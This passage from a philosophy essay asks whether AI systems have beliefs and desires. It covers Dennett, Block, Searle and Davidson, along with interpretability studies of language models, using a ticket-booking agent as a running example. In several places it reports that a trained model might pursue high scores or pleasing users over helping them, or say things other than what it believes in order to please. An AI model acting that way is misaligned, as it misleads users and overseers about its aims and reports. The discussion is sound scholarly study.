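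Ten years later, Dennett made a much stronger claim. He wrote that any system whose behaviour we can predict reliably and extensively by ascribing beliefs and desires to it is "in the fullest sense of the word a believer", and that there is nothing more to believing something than this. In his view, we can choose whether to treat a system this way, but whether doing so would successfully predict its behaviour is an objective fact.

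Dennett defended this with a thought experiment he owed to Robert Nozick. Suppose that Martians are such good physicists that they can predict human behaviour particle by particle. They can predict the exact finger movements a stockbroker makes when he phones in an order for 500 shares in General Motors. Dennett argues that the broker is a believer, and not only from our more limited point of view, even though the Martians do not need to ascribe beliefs to him. The broker could have placed the same order with countless other movements, or another broker could have placed it, and the market would have responded in the same way. The Martians would miss this pattern if they saw only particles. Similarly, the Lyon agent could have bought the ticket through another site with quite different tokens, and someone who tracked only the activations would not see what the two purchases had in common.

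In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) proposes that data contain a real pattern if some description of them is shorter than a full list of the data, whether or not anyone has found that description. For example, one can describe any picture made of 900 black and white dots by listing the colour of every dot, which takes 900 bits. If the dots form vertical bars with a few stray dots, "bars ten dots wide, with these exceptions" is a shorter description. If the dots are random, no description is shorter than the list.

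He then applies this to the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are either on or off. At each step, a cell with exactly two neighbours that are on stays as it is, a cell with exactly three comes on or stays on, and every other cell goes off. These rules are the whole physics of the grid. In principle, one could lay out a configuration, perhaps ten trillion cells in size, that works as a computer and plays chess. One could predict its moves by calculating every cell for hundreds of thousands of steps, or just by working out White's best move. The second method may go wrong if the program plays badly, but it saves an enormous amount of work. The chess-playing pattern is still there even though we know everything about the mechanism.

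Dennett calls this view mild realism. He compares beliefs to centres of gravity, which are abstract and can't be found by cutting an object open. Mild realism can leave it unsettled what someone believes. Suppose that Brown and Jones interpret a woman called Ella differently. Both predict her behaviour well over the years, and each attributes his own errors to noise. Then they disagree about whether she will kill herself. Dennett thinks there may be no deeper fact about which of them is right about her beliefs, even after one prediction comes true. This makes it hard to identify an agent's reason for acting. Larry wants a haircut and a cream soda, and either desire predicts that he will go to Gus the Barber. Watching whether he stays when the soda has run out might show which desire he acted on, but on Dennett's view, some cases like this may have no answer.

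### Thermostats and lecterns

The computer scientist John McCarthy ascribed beliefs to machines much simpler than chess computers. In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979), he argued that ascribing a belief to a machine is legitimate when it expresses the same information about the machine as it would about a person, and useful when it helps us understand, predict, repair or improve the machine. On this basis he ascribed three beliefs to a thermostat: that the room is too cold, that it is too hot, and that it is OK. He also gave it the goal that the room should be OK. He accepted that nobody needs these ascriptions to understand a thermostat, but he thought they were legitimate anyway and that such a simple case made it clearer what ascribing a belief involves.

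Many people would take this as a reason to reject the whole approach. If a thermostat wants the room to be warmer, believes it is too cold, and so turns on the heating, it seems to meet Davidson's conditions for acting for a reason. "Action" would then no longer distinguish agents from appliances. Some cases are worse than the thermostat. Dennett notes that the intentional stance works a little on clams, and on apple trees that are "cautious" about concluding that spring has come. An electrician once explained to him how to protect a water pump from lightning by saying that lightning wants to find the best way to the ground. And one can predict with complete success that a lectern will stay where it is by supposing that it believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to remain there.

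Dennett rules out the lectern because we already knew it would stay put and made up beliefs and desires to match, so the intentional stance adds nothing. He doesn't rule out the thermostat, but he thinks its beliefs have very little content. It has no concept of heat or of a boiler, and the same device could control the water in a tank or the speed of a train if it were connected to a different sensor and switch. So the most we can say is that it believes some A is too F, without specifying what A or F stands for.

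Now suppose we give the thermostat an eye that can recognise shivering people and enough knowledge of geography to infer that Winnipeg in December is cold, and we let it choose its fuel and buy it from the cheapest dealer. With each addition, it becomes harder to connect the device to anything but the heating of a room, and what its states are about becomes more specific. Dennett thinks there is no single moment at which it starts to have real beliefs.

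The Lyon agent is high on this scale. The record it works from mentions a city, a deadline, fares and arrival times, so nobody could connect that run of the system to a water tank and expect it to do anything useful. Someone could connect it to a fake booking site, and it might well carry on as before. Dennett would not think this disqualifies it, because a person moved to a perfect copy of the Earth would not notice either. The relevant question is how many differences the system would detect. One useful test would be whether the agent balks if the fake site offers an eleven-minute train from London to Lyon.

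If Dennett is right, then having a reason is a matter of degree, and so is acting. This leaves no sharp line between thermostats and agents, but many useful distinctions have blurred edges. The more serious worry is that a machine's behaviour might fit ascriptions of beliefs and desires very well, and yet the machine might still lack something that having them requires.

### What predictive success is evidence for

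If the beliefs and desires that the intentional stance ascribes are fictions, the stance's success doesn't show whether a machine acts for reasons. On Davidson's account, a belief and a pro-attitude must cause the action, and a fictional belief causes nothing. We can still say that the Lyon agent wants something, just as we can say that lightning does, but its purchase is then an action only figuratively.

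The 1981 reading is at the other extreme, since it makes success sufficient. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *AI Wellbeing*, borrow a distinction from the philosopher William Child. On *pure* interpretationism, a system has certain beliefs if one can suitably interpret it as having them. On *supplemented* interpretationism, this is enough only if some further background condition holds. Pure interpretationism may imply that thermometers have beliefs, which gives its defenders a motive to supplement it. As Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini understand him, Dennett adds the condition that ascribing beliefs and desires must explain the system better than treating it as a physical object or an artefact would.

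Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think that some AI systems meet this condition. Their main example is a simulated town called Smallville, where each character is a language model connected to a store of written memories and plans. The designers gave one character the goal of holding a Valentine's Day party. The character invited the other residents, asked what they would like to do there, and worked their answers into the plans. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini say that little besides this goal unifies the character's many conversations that day.

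List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, offers a third reading. He finds Dennett's definition too dependent on the interpreter, and proposes that the usefulness of the stance is evidence of agency but not what agency consists in. Similarly, a driving licence is evidence that someone can drive, but is not itself the ability to drive. Physicists also believe in gravity because it explains so much, without supposing that gravity is the success of their explanations. List thinks the evidence is strongest when the stance is indispensable, meaning that we could not adequately explain what the system does without it.

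His main concern is free will, which he takes to require intentional agency, alternative possibilities and control over one's actions. A reader can accept what he says about agency without accepting the rest. He thinks we have good reason to regard many AI systems as agents with beliefs and desires, though he does not claim to show that any particular system has free will.

List suggests that when a system is so complex that only intentional explanations are feasible in practice, the case for calling it an agent resembles the case for calling a human an agent. But sometimes we lack other explanations only because we are ignorant. Nobody can predict next month's weather molecule by molecule, and this doesn't suggest that the weather has beliefs. The intentional explanation must also make risky predictions that come true. And if researchers one day learn to predict language models from their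 internal workings, intentional explanations will become less indispensable even though the models haven't changed. That would be absurd if agency consisted in indispensability, but it is less of a problem if indispensability is only evidence of agency, because evidence can weaken as people learn more.

The evidential reading seems the best of the three for judging whether a machine acted. It explains why an interpretation's success matters, and it allows us to discover that a successful interpretation was wrong.

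### Block's lookup table

Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) gives the best-known argument against the view that a machine has beliefs and desires if ascribing them to it is useful. Block imagined programmers writing down every sensible conversation that could take place in an hour and storing them all in a machine. Whenever someone types a line, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with the exchange so far and prints the next line. For an hour, it would converse as sensibly as a person, and an interpreter could very successfully ascribe beliefs and desires to it. Block thought it would have no more intelligence than a toaster, because the programmers did all the thinking when they made the list.

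One reply is that nobody could build the machine. If only ten words could sensibly come next at each point, there would be 10<sup>100</sup> possible conversations of a hundred words, but the observable universe contains only about 10<sup>80</sup> atoms. Dennett stresses, in a related point about the brain, that the number of cases a system must deal with explodes as the range of things it can do grows. A finite system that copes with them all must therefore contain some compact and general way of representing its situation, so success across many cases is some evidence about how a system works internally.

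This is a good defence of the evidential reading, but it does not refute Block's argument, which requires only that the machine be logically possible, not that anyone could build it. Block argued that if we can coherently describe something that behaves in the right way without a mind, then having a mind cannot consist simply in behaving that way. An interpretationist can add a condition that rules out lookup tables, but this admits that the machine's internal workings matter. Or they can insist that the table has beliefs, which few people find credible.

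A language model isn't a table of this kind, since it has far too few weights to list all the conversations it can have. But it may have memorised passages from its training data, and when a question is covered by one of those passages, its behaviour may be close to looking up the answer. If the Lyon trip matched a worked example in the training data, the agent's sensible choice of train would be poor evidence that it had weighed the deadline against the fare. Its handling of an unusual request would be better evidence.

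### When a design explanation is available

A complete physical explanation does not exclude one in terms of reasons, as Davidson argued. A common objection to ascribing beliefs to a machine, that engineers can explain it without them, therefore fails as a general principle. List makes the same point about AI systems, which we can describe either as algorithms or as agents.

Still, on the supplemented and evidential readings, an equally good rival explanation counts against the ascription. List reasons this way about simple machines such as thermostats, which we don't need to treat as choosing anything because we can explain them mechanically. He says the same of a chess computer, which we can describe as following a fixed rule from each position to the next. He and Dennett therefore disagree about the chess computer, which was Dennett's leading example of something that people *had* to treat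 as an intentional system.

The disagreement is about what counts as having another explanation. Some rule maps each position to a move, but a rule of this kind exists for any deterministic system, and nobody can predict a game just from knowing that it exists. If stating the rule means saying "choose the move with the highest value for winning", the explanation still refers to a goal, as List acknowledges in a footnote. So for a strong chess program, Dennett seems to have the stronger position, at least if the question is which explanation people can use.

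The obvious design explanation of a language model's output is that the model produces the sort of text its training made likely. This is true, but it yields a prediction only if one knows which text is likely. In the Lyon case, the easiest way to find out is to ask what a competent assistant would write if it wanted a cheap ticket and knew about the coach, so the design explanation relies on the intentional one. This adds only limited support to the case for the intentional stance, because readers also predict what a character in a novel will do by ascribing beliefs to the character. On the role-play view, the success of the stance shows only that the model is good at continuing a story about an assistant.

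Anandi Hattiangadi put forward a blunter version of this objection at a Montreal symposium in May 2026. According to Facal (2026), in *Comparative Perspectives on Agency*, she argued that language models reproduce statistical patterns in what people have written, and that behaving like an agent is no evidence of being one. But behaving like an agent is some evidence of being one, unless another explanation makes the behaviour just as likely. Imitation is such an explanation in some cases. If people with desires often write "I wanted to keep the cost down", a system that imitates their writing will produce the sentence whether or not it has desires. Imitation does not so easily explain why a system succeeds at a long task in circumstances that no one has written about.

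When the intentional stance fails to make sense of a system's behaviour, that counts against ascribing beliefs and desires to it. Ward (2025), in *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood*, tests for agency by asking whether it is useful to describe a system in terms of beliefs and goals. He regards this as much the same as asking whether the system adapts robustly, across many environments, to achieve coherent goals. He notes that language models sometimes change their behaviour because of irrelevant features of the prompt. If the Lyon agent chose the coach whenever the user's request came as a bulleted list, we would have to ascribe a bizarre belief about bullet points or dismiss the purchase as noise. A few such cases are compatible with having beliefs, since people are irrational too, but with enough of them the interpreter is better off returning to the design stance.

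### When nobody knows what the system wants

The procedure starts from the desires that the system ought to have, which may be far from clear when the system is unfamiliar. Dennett admits that he could not predict a chess computer well without knowing its goals and its information, and in chess it is at least well known what counts as winning.

He considers a harder case, a distant planet whose inhabitants are nothing like us. If they evolved by natural selection, he says, we can assume they generally respond to their surroundings in ways that help them survive and reproduce. We can then find out what is dangerous or beneficial to them, work out what they would need to know, and start ascribing beliefs and desires to them.

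AI systems did not evolve in this way, and training is an uncertain substitute. Ward points out that a system trained by reinforcement learning may not adopt the reward as its own goal. A system that scored well by helping users might want to help them, to please them, or to obtain high scores, and all three goals would produce much the same behavior in training. If the system wants to please users, an interpreter who assumes it wants to help them will predict its behavior successfully until a case arises in which helping them would not please them.

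One reply is that the interpreter need not know the goals in advance. They can try out several and keep the ones that predict best, preferring simple goals to contrived ones. This is reasonable, and people get to know strangers the same way. But the interpreter is then using the stance to infer a goal from behaviour, rather than to predict behaviour from an assumed goal, and needs to see enough varied behaviour to tell the candidate goals apart.

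### When people take the stance

Psychologists have mostly studied whether people find it natural to ascribe beliefs to a machine, which is a separate question from whether doing so predicts the machine's behavior well.

Maartje de Graaf and Bertram Malle, in *People's Explanations of Robot Behavior Subtly Reveal Mental State Inferences* (2019), found that people explained robots' behavior in the same ways as humans', including by citing beliefs and desires, although in somewhat different proportions. In *Do We Adopt the Intentional Stance Toward Humanoid Robots?* (2019), Serena Marchesi and colleagues showed people pictures of a humanoid robot and asked them to choose between a mechanical and a mental description of each scene. People leaned slightly towards the mechanical descriptions overall but preferred the mental ones for some scenes. So the same person may take different stances towards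 the same robot, depending on what it seems to be doing.

Clara Colombatto and Stephen Fleming surveyed adults in the United States for *Folk Psychological Attributions of Consciousness to Large Language Models* (2024). Most of them ascribed at least some capacity for experience to ChatGPT, and people who used it more tended to ascribe more. Experience is not the same as belief or desire, however. The public still seems reluctant to ascribe free will, judging by a 2024 study by Aníbal Astobiza that List cites.

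Marion Korosec-Serfaty told the Montreal symposium that making a system more transparent, or better at explaining itself, doesn't necessarily stop people from seeing a mind in it. Facal reports that it may even strengthen the impression in some cases. If so, people's readiness to ascribe beliefs and desires to a system partly reflects how the system presents itself, and is a poor guide to whether ascribing them is useful.

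### Formal measures of goal-directedness

Computer scientists have tried to replace such impressions with a calculation. Laurent Orseau, Simon McGregor McGill and Shane Legg did so in *Agents and Devices* (2018). They call a system a *device* if one describes it directly by a rule from inputs to outputs, and an *agent* if one describes it by a goal that its outputs serve. Each family contains many hypotheses, and each hypothesis gives some probability to the behaviour that the observer sees. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that the system is an agent:

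P(agent | behaviour) = P(behaviour | agent) × P(agent) / P(behaviour)

Here P(agent) is the prior probability of the agent family. P(behaviour | agent) is an average over all the goals in that family, weighted by their prior plausibility, and P(behaviour) is an average over both families. Inventing a peculiar goal to fit the behaviour adds little to the agent family's average, because such a goal starts with a low weight. The lectern is classified as a device because "it stays put" is very simple and predicts its behaviour perfectly.

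An invented example shows how quickly such evidence can mount up. A delivery robot normally takes the same route to a depot. On five different days, someone blocks a different part of the route, and each time the robot takes the shortest detour. Suppose that if the robot has the goal of reaching the depot, and knows the streets, it has a 0.9 probability of taking each of these detours. Suppose that if it is only following fixed habits, the probability is 0.2. If the five days are independent, the likelihood ratio is

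(0.9 / 0.2)<sup>5</sup> = 4.5<sup>5</sup> ≈ 1,845.

The robot's behaviour is about 1,845 times as probable under the goal hypothesis as under the habit hypothesis. An observer who initially thought the habit hypothesis 100 times as likely as the goal hypothesis should now think the goal hypothesis about 18 times as likely as the habit hypothesis.

This is strong evidence against fixed habits, but the figure depends on which hypotheses one compares. A robot running a standard route-finding program would also take each detour with a probability of 0.9. The likelihood ratio between that hypothesis and the goal hypothesis is therefore 1, and the five detours do not favor either. (Dennett would deny that the two are rivals and say that the program is how the robot comes to have its goal.) The five days may also not be independent. If there was a side street on the left every time, the rule "turn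 left at an obstacle" would explain all five detours, and the last four would add very little to the first.

A better experiment would vary the obstacles and move the depot. Dennett describes the same kind of test for a mouse that has learned to take four steps and press a bar. If the bar is moved an inch further away, the mouse will take a fifth step instead of poking its nose into empty air. A test for beliefs as well as goals has to separate how things are from how they seem. Dennett imagines training a man to press the button under the longer of two pictures and then showing him an optical illusion. The man will press the button under the picture that *looks* longer. Similarly, one could falsely tell the robot that an open street was closed. If it went the long way round, that would suggest that its route depends on the information it has received and not just on the state of the street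 in front of it.

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott et al., 2024) proposes a measure of how much better one can predict a system's choices by supposing that it pursues a particular goal, with some degree of competence, than by supposing that it chooses at random. Suppose that five roads leave each junction and only one leads toward the depot. A robot that chooses at random scores 0 for the goal of reaching the depot. One that always takes the right road gets the maximum score of ln 5, or about 1.61 per junction. One that takes the right road 90% of the time and otherwise picks one of the other four at random scores about 1.15. A system also scores 0 for any goal that its choices cannot affect, such as the sun rising.

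A robot can score highly for more than one goal. The robot that always heads for the depot may score just as well for the goal of reaching the charging point beside it, until someone moves the charging point. The score also depends only on what the robot does at each junction, so a robot that worked out its route from a map would get the same score as one that made the same turns by looking them up in a table. Pure interpretationists would accept this result. But representationalists would want to know whether anything inside the robot stands for the depot, and John Searle would want to know whether that internal state means anything to the robot.

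## Whether a machine has beliefs

The Lyon agent passed over a 29-euro coach and paid 41 euros for a train. The obvious explanation is that it believed the coach would arrive at ten past one, which was too late. To be half of a primary reason, this belief needs content. It must be about something (the coach) and represent it as being a certain way (arriving at ten past one). Someone who wants to arrive cheaply by noon has no reason to prefer the train until they believe something about when the train and the coach get in. Having content also allows a belief to be true or false. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes* explains, a belief is true if the world is the way the believer takes it to be, and otherwise false. If the coach arrived at eleven, the agent's belief was false, which would explain why the user paid 12 euros too much.

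Interpretationists think an agent has a belief if ascribing it explains enough of what the agent does. Representationalists also require an inner state that has the belief's content and causes the behaviour because it has that content. Goldstein and Levinstein look for such states in a language model's activations rather than in its output text. Philosophers disagree about what gives an inner state content, so Goldstein and Levinstein collect five conditions from the leading theories and check language models against each. The state should carry information about the world, cause behaviour, play a part in something like ordinary reasoning, and mirror the structure of what it represents. It should also exist because some process selected it for doing these things.

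### A network that learned Othello

Carrying information is the least demanding condition for belief. Smoke carries information about fire, and a thermometer about temperature. On the philosopher Fred Dretske's strict definition, a state carries the information that something is true only if the probability that it is true is 1, given the state and some background conditions. Others require only that the state raise the probability. Because beliefs can be false and information in the strict sense cannot, Dretske tied content to what a state indicated while the system was learning.

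In 2023 Kenneth Li and colleagues tested whether a language model's activations carry information about something it was never shown. They trained a network on lists of moves in the board game Othello, such as "F5 D6 C3 D3", without the rules or any mention of a board. It learned to give legal moves a high probability. Othello has far too many possible positions for the network to have memorised them all, and it did just as well on games that began with an opening move the researchers had left out of its training.

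The researchers then trained probes, which are small separate programs that predict a fact from a network's activations alone. For each of the 64 squares, a probe predicted whether the square was black, white or empty. The probes were wrong only 1.7% of the time.

But the network may not have represented the board at all. The list of moves determines the position, so a probe that had learned the rules in its own training could have reconstructed the board from activations that merely preserved the list. Or the network might have represented the board but not used that representation to choose moves.

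To find out, the researchers changed the activations by hand. Goldstein and Levinstein explain the method with a simplified example. Suppose the first number in a list of activations is 1 when a certain square is black, 0 when it is empty and −1 when it is white. Researchers could run the network on a game in which the square is black and change the 1 to −1 without changing the list of moves. If the network uses this number to track the square, it should now predict moves that would be legal if the square were white. In the real experiment, the predictions changed to fit the edited board, even when no legal game could have produced that board. Since the input moves were the same, the edit must have caused the difference.

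This is good evidence that the network represented the board and used the representation, but weaker evidence that it had beliefs about the board. In 2024 other researchers suggested that the network gets from the position to the next move through thousands of narrow, one-off rules. Goldstein and Levinstein concede that this may make its behaviour look less psychological. Othello is also an unusually easy case because the list of moves completely determines the state of the board, whereas a timetable, for example, doesn't determine when the coach will arrive.

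### Evidence from larger models

The philosopher Jerry Fodor held that representations must cause behaviour in roughly the way that beliefs do in everyday reasoning. For example, someone who believes that the coach arrives at ten past one and that the appointment is at noon should conclude that the coach is too late.

The best evidence comes from circuit tracing, a method for following the intermediate steps by which a network gets from an input to an output. In 2025 Emmanuel Ameisen, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model. They found that it answered some factual questions by combining separately stored facts. For example, a model asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas could recall a memorised answer, or it could first identify the state as Texas and then identify the capital of Texas as Austin. The second method is much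 more like inference. When Haiku wrote rhyming verse, the internal features for a rhyming word became active before it wrote the line that ended in that word. It also used the same core features for a concept in English, French and Chinese, and language-specific parts of the network handled only the last step of translation. Because those core features are active whichever language the text is in, they are more plausibly representations of things than of words.

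*Activation oracles*, a 2026 paper by Adam Karvonen and colleagues, describes a newer tool, a language model trained to take activations as input and answer questions about them in ordinary language. These oracles could detect, for instance, that further training had given a model bad tendencies. Goldstein and Levinstein think oracles ease the worry about probes, since they don't have to be trained to look for one particular fact. But an oracle is still a decoder. It can show that information is present, but showing that the network uses it requires an intervention.

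Structural theories compare a representation to a map, in which distances on paper mirror distances on the ground. In 2024 Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark probed the activations of Llama-2 models, which had learned only from text, for the locations of cities and landmarks. A plot of the recovered locations closely resembled a map of the world. But sharing a structure with something is not enough to represent it, because many different things can have the same structure. A map of Lyon, for example, fits both the city and a scale model of it.

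In 2024, however, Keyon Vafa and colleagues found that networks could pass the usual navigation tests and still have incoherent internal maps of a city. Goldstein and Levinstein suggest that in such cases the representations are present but extremely complicated and heavily dependent on context. They also accept that the conditions come in degrees, and that a robot vacuum cleaner meets some of them to a small degree.

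The last condition comes from theories on which a state represents whatever it has the function of tracking. Toads, for example, have perceptual states that respond to small, dark, moving objects, and natural selection favoured these states because toads with them caught more flies. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that training plays a similar role in a network, by keeping the arrangements of weights that reduce its errors. Unlike mutation, training doesn't make its changes at random, but they see no reason why this should matter.

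A more troubling difference is that training on text rewards a network for predicting what people write, whether or not it is true. One reply is that representing the world often helps with this, since a network with some grasp of physics will better predict a physics textbook. This reply works well for textbooks, but the same network also had to predict horoscopes and out-of-date timetables, which required it to represent false claims.

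### Why information in the network may not be a belief

A believer represents many claims but takes only some of them to be true. People often mistakenly conclude that a system believes a claim because a probe can read it from the system's activations. When a model continues a novel in which the hero's coach arrives at eleven, its activations will probably carry the information that the coach arrives at eleven. If the Lyon agent reads an advertisement for a fraudulent four-euro ticket, it must represent the offer before it can reject it.

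Goldstein and Levinstein therefore suggest that a network may need an internal way of marking claims as true or false, which it uses to produce its output. Two groups reported finding such a distinction inside language models in 2023. Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann replied that the studies were flawed, and later argued that the evidence on whether language models have beliefs was still inconclusive.

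An intervention like the one on the Othello network would help show whether the Lyon agent has a belief about when the coach arrives. Suppose researchers found the state that encodes the coach's arrival time and changed it from 13:10 to 11:40 without altering the text the agent had read. If the agent then bought the coach ticket, told the user she would arrive with twenty minutes to spare and stopped looking at trains, the state would be functioning very much like a belief. If the agent instead wrote that the coach arrived at 11:40 but still bought the train ticket, the state would seem to affect only what the agent writes about the coach.

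People also mistake a machine's sentence for a belief. In Davidson's *Problems of Rationality* (2004), a computer tells its users that Alitalia Flight 19 leaves Turin for London at 8:30 on Tuesdays. The users learn this from the computer, but the computer doesn't know it, because it has no idea what flights and Tuesdays are or where Turin is. People often make the opposite mistake when a chatbot contradicts itself, and infer that it has no beliefs on the matter. Goldstein and Levinstein point out that what it says could instead differ from what it believes, for instance because it is trying to please whoever is asking.

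### Searle's Chinese Room

John Searle thought no evidence of this sort could show that running a program by itself gives a computer beliefs. In "Minds, Brains, and Programs" (1980), he imagined himself, knowing no Chinese, locked in a room with a stock of Chinese characters and a rule book in English. People outside pass in strings of characters, and he looks up their shapes in the book and passes out the strings it prescribes. Unknown to him, the strings passed in are questions, and his replies are as good as a native speaker's. Searle understands none of it, yet he is doing just what a computer does, since a program also specifies only what to do with symbols of certain shapes. He concluded that running a program cannot be enough for understanding Chinese, or for having beliefs about the things the sentences mention.

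One reply is that Searle is only part of the system. He is like the processor in a computer, and nobody claimed that the processor understands Chinese. Searle answered that he could memorise the rule book and leave the room. He would then be the whole system and would still understand no Chinese. But a defender can say that Searle's head would then contain two sets of beliefs, and he would be no more aware of the second set than he is of his own neurons. Another reply puts the room inside a robot, so that some of the symbols come from a camera and others move the robot's arms. Searle answered that the man inside would just have more symbols to sort.

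Davidson accepts Searle's premise that a program deals only with the form of symbols (their syntax) and doesn't specify what they refer to or when they are true (their semantics). But he denies that a device running the program must therefore lack semantics. It follows only that knowing the program isn't enough to know what the device thinks, or whether it thinks. Similarly, an engineer who copied a person molecule by molecule could know everything about the copy's chemistry and have no idea what was on its mind. In Davidson's view, one has to look at how the device is causally connected to the world, which a description of the rule book omits. Searle's thought experiment therefore works against the claim that the right program is sufficient for belief, but not against the claim that a computer in the right surroundings could have beliefs.

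Searle also held that "mental states are biological phenomena", like digestion. Strasser and Wilby reply in *The AI-Stance* that living things may show only one way of meeting the conditions for agency. Davidson agrees that what a thing is made of makes no difference in principle. He writes that he would not change his mind about Daniel Dennett's mental powers if Dennett turned out to be made of silicon chips. Someone who shares Searle's view needs to explain what neurons do that chips could not.

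### The octopus on the telegraph cable

In 2020 Emily Bender and Alexander Koller made a related argument about language models. They imagine two people on separate islands who send each other messages by underwater telegraph, while a very intelligent octopus listens in on the cable. The octopus can't see the islands, but it learns the patterns in the messages so well that it could imitate either person in small talk. Then one of the islanders invents a catapult and describes it to the other. Bender and Koller argue that the octopus won't understand what a catapult is or be able to predict how it works, because it has encountered only the form of the messages and never the things they are about. They argue that a language model that learns only from text is in the same position.

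Goldstein and Levinstein answer that the octopus does have an indirect causal connection to the catapult. Cats cause people to write about cats, and the writing causes states in a network. A state also doesn't have to be caused by the thing it represents. A barometer represents a coming storm because a fall in air pressure causes both the reading and the storm. They add that a clever enough octopus could form hypotheses about what sort of world would produce the messages, just as scientists formed hypotheses about things too small to see. In 2024, Adam Shai and colleagues found something similar when they trained networks on sequences generated by a hidden process. The networks' activations came to encode the probability of each hidden state of the process, given the sequence so far.

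Even so, Goldstein and Levinstein have no firm opinion about whether the octopus represents the catapult. This seems right, because the story describes what goes into the octopus but very little of what happens inside it.

The argument also applies to fewer systems than it once did, because many models now take images as well as text, and some control robot arms. The Lyon agent may have no camera, but it can recheck fares on the booking site. A booking clerk who reads the fares from a screen has no closer contact with them. Bender and Koller could reply that the clerk has been on a train. The question is then how much first-hand experience a thinker needs, which Davidson tried to answer.

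### Davidson's argument that belief requires language

Davidson's account of reasons looks friendly to machines, but his account of belief is much more demanding. In "Rational Animals" (1982), he argued that only creatures with a language have beliefs. Ludwig (2011), in *Triangulation Triangulated*, sets out the argument in three premises:

1. Having any belief, desire or similar state requires a background of beliefs.
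2. Having a belief requires having the concept of belief.
3. Having the concept of belief requires having a language.

Strasser and Wilby illustrate the first premise with someone who intends to pour a cup of coffee. This person must believe that coffee is a liquid and understand what pouring is. Without such beliefs, their desire for coffee would not make sense of what they are doing with the pot.

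The second premise depends on the idea of error. In Davidson's example, he believes he has a coin in his pocket. If he reaches in and is surprised to find nothing, he realises his belief was wrong, so he must have the idea of a reality that doesn't depend on what he believes. He thought nobody could have beliefs without this idea.

Davidson supported the third premise with an analogy. Someone bolted to the ground could see an object's direction but could not work out its distance. Someone free to move could find the distance by looking from two places and triangulating. He held that the idea of an objective world also requires two points of view, which must belong to different creatures who communicate about the same thing.

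Davidson later also used triangulation to explain what determines the object of a thought. When a woman watches a riot on television, the causes of her thought include light from the screen, the screen, the signal in the cable, the broadcasting station and the riot. Davidson suggested that she is thinking about the cause at which her causal chain crosses that of someone else who is responding both to the same thing and to her. But as Ludwig (2020) notes in *Triangulating on Thought and Norms*, two people watching the same television share nearly all these causes, back to the Big Bang, so the crossing doesn't single out one of them.

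Ludwig also doubts that a person needs others to discover an error. Someone alone can find a mistake by rechecking a calculation, or can think they see a man on a hillside, walk closer and realize it is a withered tree. Claudine Verheggen defends Davidson by combining the two uses of triangulation. She argues that the lone walker could not have had a definite thought about a man or a tree in the first place, because only communication gives thoughts definite contents. Ludwig suspects that this argument is circular, because it assumes that some independent fact must fix what a thought is about, and Davidson's case for that assumption relies on the claim that thought requires language.

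Roskies, in *Davidson on Believers*, objects that animals' behavior often makes good sense if we ascribe beliefs and desires to them. Davidson would not deny beliefs to a person who kept silent, so he needs a reason to treat speech as special, and she thinks his arguments don't give one. These objections leave the third premise without adequate support, but they don't affect the first, which counts most heavily against simple machines.

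### What Davidson said about computers

Davidson discussed computers in two 1990 essays, "Turing's Test" and "Representation and Interpretation". He saw no reason in principle why an artefact could not think, want things and act, but he thought the computers he knew of fell far short. He argued that to play chess, one must want to win, or at least understand winning, which requires some general idea of games and rules. He wrote that information and even goals may be represented *in* a system, but the system doesn't *have* them until it has much of the basic information that people have.

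He also thought Turing's test was a poor test of thought because it doesn't let the questioner see enough of what is outside the machine, not because it ignores what is inside. Sensible English on a screen must come from somebody's thought, but it may be only the programmer's. To find out whether the machine means anything by "dog", an interpreter has to watch how its use of the word depends on dogs that both of them can observe.

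Davidson thought even that is not enough, because thoughts require a history. Engineers could program a computer that has a camera to produce "That's a dog" whenever a dog is in view. If the computer had never encountered a dog before, he saw no reason to think it meant anything by this. He took the same view of an exact duplicate of himself created when lightning strikes a rotten log. The duplicate would greet his friends and seem to remember them, but it would have no thoughts. Ludwig thinks this gives history too much weight. When we check which concepts someone has, we look at what they can do now, and Davidson's own method of interpretation relies on how a creature is disposed to behave.

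A current language model does much better on the web of beliefs than the computer with the flight times does. The model can explain what a flight is, where Turin is and what comes after Tuesday, and the tracing experiments suggest that it can combine such facts.

Suppose the Lyon agent finds that the fare has gone up, writes that its earlier figure is out of date, and searches again. A thermostat also responds to change, but it doesn't classify any of its earlier states as mistaken. The agent could be imitating how people correct themselves. Rechecking the other conclusions it had drawn from the old fare would be stronger evidence that it recognizes its error.

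The requirement of a shared world is the hardest for a chatbot to meet, because it has someone to communicate with but usually nothing that both of them can observe. The Lyon agent and its user can look up the same train and correct each other about it. Davidson would probably have found this insufficient, since he thought that a thinking artefact would have to resemble a person physically in important ways and to have learned from interacting with things itself. A robot that had learned the word "train" from people on a station platform would be a much stronger candidate. But he allowed that thoughtfulness is a matter of degree, as it is in a growing child, so even on his view the Lyon agent could be part of the way to believing that the coach gets in at ten past one.

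## What it would take for a machine to want something

Suppose the Lyon agent does believe that the coach arrives at ten past one. This belief gives the agent a reason to buy the train ticket only if it also wants to get the user there by noon. Something can carry information without wanting anything, as a station timetable does. Similarly, the Othello network kept track of the board, but nothing in the experiment suggested that it wanted Black or White to win.

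Beliefs are also easier to look for than desires. A belief about the coach should usually change when news of the coach changes, so researchers know what to compare it with. But as Ludwig points out, what a desire is about doesn't typically correlate with how things are, because desires have the opposite direction of fit. For example, someone can want peace while living through nothing but war. So we have to infer what people want from what they do, given what they believe.

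Philosophers also disagree about what a desire is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) describes a woman, Nora, who wants tea. She tends to make herself some, she feels an urge if she can't, the thought of tea pleases her and keeps coming back, and tea seems to her like a good idea. In people these effects mostly go together, so it rarely matters which is essential, but a machine may have some without the others. Schroeder (2006), in *Desire*, finds that philosophers who want their theory to fit with science mainly take the essence of desire to be action, pleasure, or a kind of learning. Others think that to want something is to see it as good.

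### Reward, value estimate and goal

The common claim that a reinforcement-learning program "wants reward" conflates three different things. Suppose a program learns to find a coin in training mazes where the coin always happens to be in the top right corner.

The training software produces the *reward signal*, for example 1 when the player reaches the coin and 0 for every other move. The player does not have to receive this number as an input, and after training the developers can switch the signal off without affecting how the player behaves.

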